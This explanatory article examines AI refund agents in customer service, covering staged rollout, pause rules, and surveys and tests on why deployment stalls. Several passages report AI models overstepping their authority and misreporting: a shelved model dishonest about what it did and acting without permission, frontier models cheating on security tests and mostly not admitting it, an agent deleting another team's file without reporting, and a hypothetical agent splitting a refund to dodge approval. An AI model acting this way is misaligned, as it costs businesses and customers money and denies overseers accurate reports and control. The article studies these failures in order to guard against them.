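|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Prepare refunds that staff check and send | 300 drafts without a violation |
| Small refunds | Refund up to $50 to the original card for half of customers | 300 audited refunds without a violation |
| Normal limits | Refund up to the usual cap for all customers | Continue sampling |

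Staff handle gift cards and email changes throughout. Companies often begin with a small share of customers, but this can take too long for a small shop. At 50 returns a day, and assuming every refund is within the $50 cap, 5% of customers would take about four months to produce 300 refunds. Half of customers would take 12 days, and the cap limits the loss on each mistake.

A new model, prompt, tool or rule can invalidate the results of earlier stages, so the shop should rerun its tests after every change and repeat the draft stage after a large one. It should give each combination of model, prompt, tools and rules a single version number, so that staff can restore the whole previous combination if a new one causes trouble. Restoring only the old model might pair it with instructions written for the new one.

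A rollback does not recover money already lost, and staff still need to search the log for every action the faulty version took, correct the wrong ones and tell the customers affected. A rollback may also be impossible because the supplier has withdrawn the old model, so the shop should keep a scripted bot or a staff queue ready as a substitute.

The shop should write its rules for pausing the agent before launch, when nobody is under pressure to keep it running:

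- If a refund reaches the wrong person, or a refund is missing from the log, the software stops all refunds by the agent.
- If the policy check or the log stops working, the software blocks every write action.
- If auditors find more violations than the current stage allows, the agent goes back to drafting.
- If failures concentrate on one kind of request, staff take over that kind.

During a pause, the agent can still answer questions with its read-only tools, unless the pause is for showing customers the wrong data. A named person decides when to restart it, after the team has fixed the cause and added the failed case to the tests.

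## Whether governance or model capability holds back deployment

Within a few weeks, a shop with good tests, a log and rules for pausing its agent could let the agent pay small refunds. Yet many companies keep staff involved in much of what their agents do, and the people who sell, build and study agents disagree about why.

Some blame governance for holding back deployment. They argue that models are good enough, but companies haven't settled what agents may do, who answers for their mistakes or how to audit them. Mui writes that the hard part of enterprise AI "is not making models smarter". Salesforce sells the kind of controls he recommends. Smith (2026), in *Before You Deploy an AI Agent, Decide What It Can Do*, argues that a good demo doesn't show how an agent will handle messy records and an unusual request. Smith's post is on the blog of a company that sells tools for organizing data.

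Others blame reliability, because models still fail too often on long or unusual cases. The main evidence is in *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers work at three universities, the bank Intesa Sanpaolo and IBM, which sells agent software. Amazon, Google and SAP, which also sell it, helped fund the study. Salesforce partly shares this view, since Thattai complained about models that are only 90% consistent.

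A newer explanation is that capable models don't reliably stay within their authority. Such a model could issue a correct refund without permission, or report a check it never made. OpenAI gave similar reasons for shelving a model in September 2026. Gray Swan, a startup that sells AI security, and the UK government's AI Security Institute both test for this behavior.

These explanations may apply to different decisions. A company decides whether to launch an agent, and then how much the agent may do without staff. A missing audit log might not delay the launch but could still be a reason not to let the agent handle gift cards.

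### The survey behind a headline

Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) appeared in November under a headline saying that half of companies had confirmed unauthorized actions by AI agents. It summarizes an October 13 report from Salt Security, which sells protection for APIs, the interfaces through which programs, including agents, use other systems. Salt surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals.

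For *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026), Salt Security asked whether an AI agent had done anything in the past 12 months that the organization "did not intend, expect, or explicitly authorize", and 49.8% of respondents confirmed or suspected that one had. The headline and a heading on Salt's own page leave out the suspicions. Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* (2026) points out that the figure is not a rate of proven violations and that the sample doesn't represent all organizations that use agents.

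The question also doesn't separate the three explanations, because a company would answer yes in each of the following cases. If an agent issues a gift card because nobody limited its access token, the company never explicitly authorized that, and the cause is poor governance. If the agent misreads a date and refunds an order after 31 days, the company didn't intend the refund, and the cause is an unreliable model. If the agent splits a $180 refund in two to avoid staff approval, it has exceeded its authority.

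Among those who answered yes, 53.9% mentioned external API calls or transactions, and 41.9% (about a fifth of all respondents) mentioned changed or deleted data. Neither category shows how many cases involved customers.

In Salt's survey, only 12.5% of respondents could consistently trace everything all their agents did, and 17.5% could automatically stop a misbehaving agent. Another 56.1% could intervene manually within minutes, which may be fast enough to limit a slow series of mistakes but not to stop one large payment.

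Other surveys report even more incidents. AIwire's *SailPoint Research Reveals AI Agents as Enterprise Security Blind Spot* (2025) covers a survey by SailPoint, which sells identity security. Mascellino's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026) covers one by the research firm EMA. The AI security company Zenity commissioned another from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association.

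| Survey | What the agents did | Organizations affected |
|---|---|---|
| SailPoint, 2025 (AIwire) | Took unintended actions | 80% |
| EMA, 2026 (Mascellino) | Acted beyond their intended scope | 65% |
| Zenity, 2026 (Cloud Security Alliance) | Exceeded their intended permissions | 53% |
| Salt, 2026 (Salt Security) | Did something unintended, unexpected or unauthorized, including suspected cases | 49.8% |

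The surveys asked different people different questions, so their results don't show that agents' behavior improved between 2025 and 2026. In each survey, though, respondents whose job is to prevent unwanted actions considered them common.

### Launching without the controls

In an earlier survey by Salt Security (2026), almost half of 327 security professionals said concerns about API security had delayed an AI deployment, although some coverage describes the question as covering any software release.

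Many companies appear to deploy agents without waiting for governance. In Salt's later survey, 86.4% of organizations had agents, far more than could trace or stop them. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that agents can act without a person's approval at 70% of organizations, while only 49% can audit everything their agents do. At least 21% of organizations (70% minus 49%) therefore let agents act with neither human approval nor a full audit.

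Many companies also have rules that they don't enforce. In a survey by Delinea, another identity security company, 99.7% of respondents said their organization had a formal policy on what data AI may access, but only about 51% said that anything checked access against the policy in real time (Campus Technology, *Survey Reveals Data Governance Enforcement Gap for Agentic AI Tools*, 2026). *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a quarter of companies run agents on APIs, and four in ten have yet to work out how those agents log in.

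Many of these companies deployed agents despite missing controls, so weak governance seems to make deployments riskier more often than it prevents them. However, surveys like these could easily miss a company that abandoned its agent because nobody would take responsibility for it.

Governance may have more influence on how much companies let their agents do. In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 53% of organizations let agents handle low-risk tasks alone but had people review riskier actions. Another 24% kept people involved in most tasks, and only 13% ran agents fully autonomously. Campus Technology's *Agentic AI Moves from Pilot Phase to Production* (2026) reports that research by Caylent, which helps businesses use Amazon's cloud, similarly found agents moving into regular use under strict conditions.

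We can't infer the cause of those limits from the limits alone. A company might require approval for a $180 gift card because it has no policy check, because its model makes mistakes, or because it wants a second person to review any gift card, including one issued by an employee.

### What the builders report

Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that build agents and surveyed 306 practitioners, then focused on the 86 whose systems were already in use or in a pilot. When asked about their top challenge, 38% chose core technical performance, which covers reliability, robustness and scalability. Another 17% chose compliance, and 3% chose governance.

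This is the best evidence for the reliability explanation, but it is biased. Developers work on technical performance and security staff work on permissions and logs, and each group named the problem it works on. The 86 systems had also already passed any governance checks their companies required, so the sample excludes projects that legal departments stopped.

In the interviews, seven of the 20 teams lacked adequate tests and had to rely on expert review while they wrote their own. Five reported that errors increased with task complexity. For five, old systems with their own security and compliance requirements limited what the agent could do. Some teams had more than one of these problems. The most common problem was therefore a lack of proof that the agent worked well enough. A company in that position may have a good enough model but be unable to show it, so neither a better model nor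 clearer permissions would be enough to justify a launch.

The teams dealt with unreliable models by restricting them. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 16 of the 20 interviewed teams used structured workflows. Agents that served outside customers had especially tight limits, such as fixed sequences of actions and mandatory approval at critical steps. So a company can have strict governance because its model is unreliable, and researchers who only count approvals will then attribute to governance a problem that began with the model.

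This evidence is probably weaker now that stronger models are available. The teams that named their models used ones such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which are now several generations old. But replacing the model doesn't always help. One team kept an old model running alongside its successor because the new one broke parts of its workflow.

### Companies that expanded or retreated

The digital bank Nubank provides some of the best public evidence of expanding deployment. According to PYMNTS's *Governance Gives AI Agents Permission to Grow Up* (2026), Nubank has more than 100 million users and uses agents to help customers with matters such as card delivery, debt and credit limits. In a large test on card delivery, a newer agent raised the share of customers who solved their problem without staff by 29 percentage points over earlier versions. A score based on whether customers would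 recommend the service rose by 37 points.

Despite the article's title, this result fits the reliability explanation at least as well. Nubank was already using agents in a regulated business, and improving them produced much better results. The test compared versions of the agent, so it can't show how much governance contributed or whether customers would have done better with a person.

PYMNTS also mentions Experian, which launched a system for running agents in lending, and HSBC, which expects a partnership with Google Cloud to support more than 200 new uses of AI over two years. A product launch and a plan are evidence of interest more than of success.

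Two well-known retreats from AI customer service began with staffing decisions. In early 2024 the payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, then reversed the decision in August. The bank admitted it had misjudged whether it needed the roles, and the union said call volumes were rising.

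Both companies kept using AI, and neither publicly blamed missing permissions or audit logs. Their explanations suggest the problem was service quality, which includes both reliability and whether customers wanted to talk to a machine. But the companies chose which explanations to give, and outsiders would need their error rates, complaints and call volumes to know whether the AI had failed or managers had cut too many staff.

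### Failures that a better model or a check removes

Experiments are better than surveys at separating causes, because researchers can change the model or the controls and leave everything else alone. The table applies the results of earlier experiments to the shop:

| Failure | With a stronger model | With an outside check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent drops a fact when it hands work to another agent | Rare | Remains, unless code stores the fact |
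| The agent misunderstands an unusual request | Less common | Remains, but does less damage |
| The agent tries to refund a stranger's order | Less common | Gone, if every refund passes through the check |
| The agent pays twice because the payment system was slow | Remains | Gone, if the payment system accepts idempotency keys |
| The agent never offers a refund that the customer is owed | Less common | Remains |
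| The agent makes a false promise in the chat | Less common | Remains, unless the check covers replies |
| A programmer typed 300 days instead of 30 | Remains | Remains |
| A thief uses the customer's open session | Remains | Remains, up to the cap |

The failures that remain after both remedies come from people, who have to write the rules correctly, decide what the policy means and choose how to verify customers. This is governance in the ordinary sense. A model can draft the rules, but no new model will do the whole job for the shop.

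Preventing forbidden actions also doesn't ensure that an agent completes its task. FORGE, an outside check, closed about a fifth of the gap between three frontier models' average airline results and a perfect score, and about a tenth of the gap in retail. BMO's graph, which also controls the order of steps, closed nearly nine tenths of the gap in telecom and under half in retail with a cheaper model. Most of the remaining gap came from ordinary failures to do the task properly every time.

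The graph makes an agent more reliable by taking decisions away from the model, so its success could be evidence either that models need more control or that they aren't good enough to go without it. For a shop, that distinction matters much less than how clear the procedure is. The best agents now pass nearly all of τ²-bench's telecom tasks but only about half of τ³-bench's banking tasks, which require long searches through internal documents. A shop that can't yet automate simple returns should probably look at its own controls and systems first, while a bank that wants an agent to settle complicated disputes may still have to wait for better models.

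### Instagram as a test case

The Instagram recovery tool fits the governance explanation best, because Meta gave it access to password resets without a working check on the email address. If Meta's account is right, the model stayed within its authority, and a more capable model would have sent the same password reset links.

But the incident is evidence about what causes harm, which is a different question from what prevents deployment. Meta launched the tool with controls missing and kept most of its other support products running after the attack. If anything, the case suggests that a large company can deploy too early because nobody notices that a control is missing.

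### Models that exceed their authority

OpenAI's decision in September to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of overstepping that delayed a release. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for The Wall Street Journal that the company had planned to release the model in October. It was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse in two ways: it wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it would go ahead without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

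The model got better at the work while getting worse at respecting limits, which supports the idea that a model can become more skilled without becoming more restrained. The case is weaker evidence about customer service, because OpenAI held back one model and a company with a refund agent could keep using an older one.

Overstepping isn't limited to one developer. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on tests of five frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. The institute counted as cheating any attempt to reach the goal by breaking the test's rules or going outside the task, such as looking up the answer online or attacking the wrong system.

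The Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊，GPT-5.4比例最高* (茄子, 2026) states that GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, so the rate didn't steadily rise or fall with newer versions. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The institute thinks cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, not only on how capable it is.

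Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December, compares 20 models on how often their agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

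These are some of the results, including figures from a Ukrainian report, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026):

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
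| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. An agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the gap between OpenAI's best model and Anthropic's. The gap between Google's two models is too large for one scenario to explain, so a company can't judge a model by its developer. It should be especially careful when choosing on price, since Flash is Google's cheaper line.

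GPT-6.2 Astra's score also suggests that developers can reduce overstepping fairly quickly. Gray Swan's report on the model is dated November 17, seven weeks after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. However, the two models' results come from different tests, so they don't measure the improvement directly.

### What these tests mean for a refund agent

The UK institute's runs were cybersecurity exercises, and Gray Swan's scenarios include jobs such as clearing shared storage, which require much broader access than a refund agent needs. An agent that can only propose a refund on the signed-in customer's order cannot delete another team's files. A score of 62.8% therefore doesn't mean that an agent would cheat on that share of refunds.

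Some of the behavior would still carry over to customer service. In one of the UK institute's runs, a configuration error made the task impossible, but the model kept trying and ran code that contacted an internet service outside the institute, which set off a security alert. Refund agents receive impossible requests every day. When the policy check blocks a gift card, an agent with the same tendency might look for another way to issue it, or falsely tell the customer that it is on its way. The order freeze and the software-written confirmations described earlier would deal with both problems, so the risk is greatest at companies without such controls.

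*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers the argument that cheating on unimportant tasks is a warning about more important ones. According to InternetUA, research that Anthropic published in August found that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways, which gives the argument some support. A shop can test its own agent without settling the general question. It can give the agent 100 requests that policy forbids, leave several tempting workarounds open in a test system, and count how often the agent tries one.

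### Integration, liability, cost and customers

Companies may also hold back for reasons that have little to do with any of the three explanations.

Integration can hold back deployment when an old order system doesn't support narrow permissions or can't report whether a refund succeeded. Five of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had this kind of trouble. Writing another policy won't help if the order system can't enforce it. The problem is easy to mistake for one of governance because the visible symptom is that the agent has no safe permission to use.

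**Liability.** *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 600 security chiefs surveyed by the security company Trellix worried about being personally liable for what agents do. Proving that an agent caused an incident is part of the difficulty. Only 26% of 300 business leaders were very confident that they could do so, according to a survey by Arkose Labs, which sells fraud protection, cited in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026). Nearly all (97%) expected a serious security or fraud incident involving AI agents within a year, though these could include attacks by other people's agents.

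Fear of liability could plausibly delay a launch even when the sums are small. Air Canada lost only C$812.02, but its reputation suffered considerably. A daily cap on the money an agent can lose does not limit damage to the company's reputation.

**Cost.** The teams in Pan and colleagues' study found the running costs of their models negligible compared with the wages of doctors or senior engineers. Customer service staff earn less, and the controls cost money to build, so the same model and controls can be a good investment for a company that handles many refunds but a doubtful one for a company that handles few. Suppose a company spends $60,000 on connecting systems, writing rules and testing, and saves $3 on each refund the agent handles. A shop with 50 refunds a day would need 400 days to recover the money, while a retailer with 5,000 a day would need four.

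In a Gartner survey published in July 2024, 64% of customers said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. Few of them had probably dealt with an agent that could pay a refund, so their answers may reflect experience with scripted bots. Klarna's experience suggests that the preference still matters to companies, and California's new law on reaching a person may reinforce it. Even with a safe and accurate agent, a company could lose customers who want to talk to a person.

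### Data that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would change the model and the controls separately. A group of similar companies, or the branches of a large one, could receive different combinations at random. Researchers would then measure the share of requests that managers allow the agent to complete without staff, along with the losses from mistakes. Each explanation predicts a different result:

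| Change | If governance is the barrier | If reliability is the barrier | If overstepping is the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model, same controls | Little change | Large increase | Little change, or a decrease |
| Better controls, same model | Large increase | Small increase | Increase, if the controls contain the model |
| Equally skilled model that oversteps less | Little change | Little change | Large increase |

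If none of these changes made much difference, integration, liability, cost or customers would be the likelier cause.

Nobody appears to have run such an experiment, but a single shop can learn a lot from the requests its agent passes to staff. For each request, the software can record whether the agent lacked permission, failed at the task, or couldn't reach a system, or whether the customer asked for a person. When permission was the problem, the agent can draft what it would have done, and the shop can compare the draft with what staff decided.

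Suppose the shop collects 300 of the agent's drafts for gift card requests. If three are wrong, the approval rule probably costs more than it saves, and the shop could let the agent issue small gift cards without approval. If 45 are wrong, the rule is worth keeping and the shop needs a better agent. Somebody should check the disagreements between the staff and the agent before counting them as the agent's errors, because the staff will sometimes be wrong.

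Researchers also need information about projects that never launched. Pan and colleagues studied agents that were running, and the security surveys mostly measure worries and incidents. A useful record, made at the time of the decision, would include a company's reasons for delaying or cancelling an agent, along with the test results and missing controls that managers knew about. Someone with no security product, agent or model to sell should collect this information.
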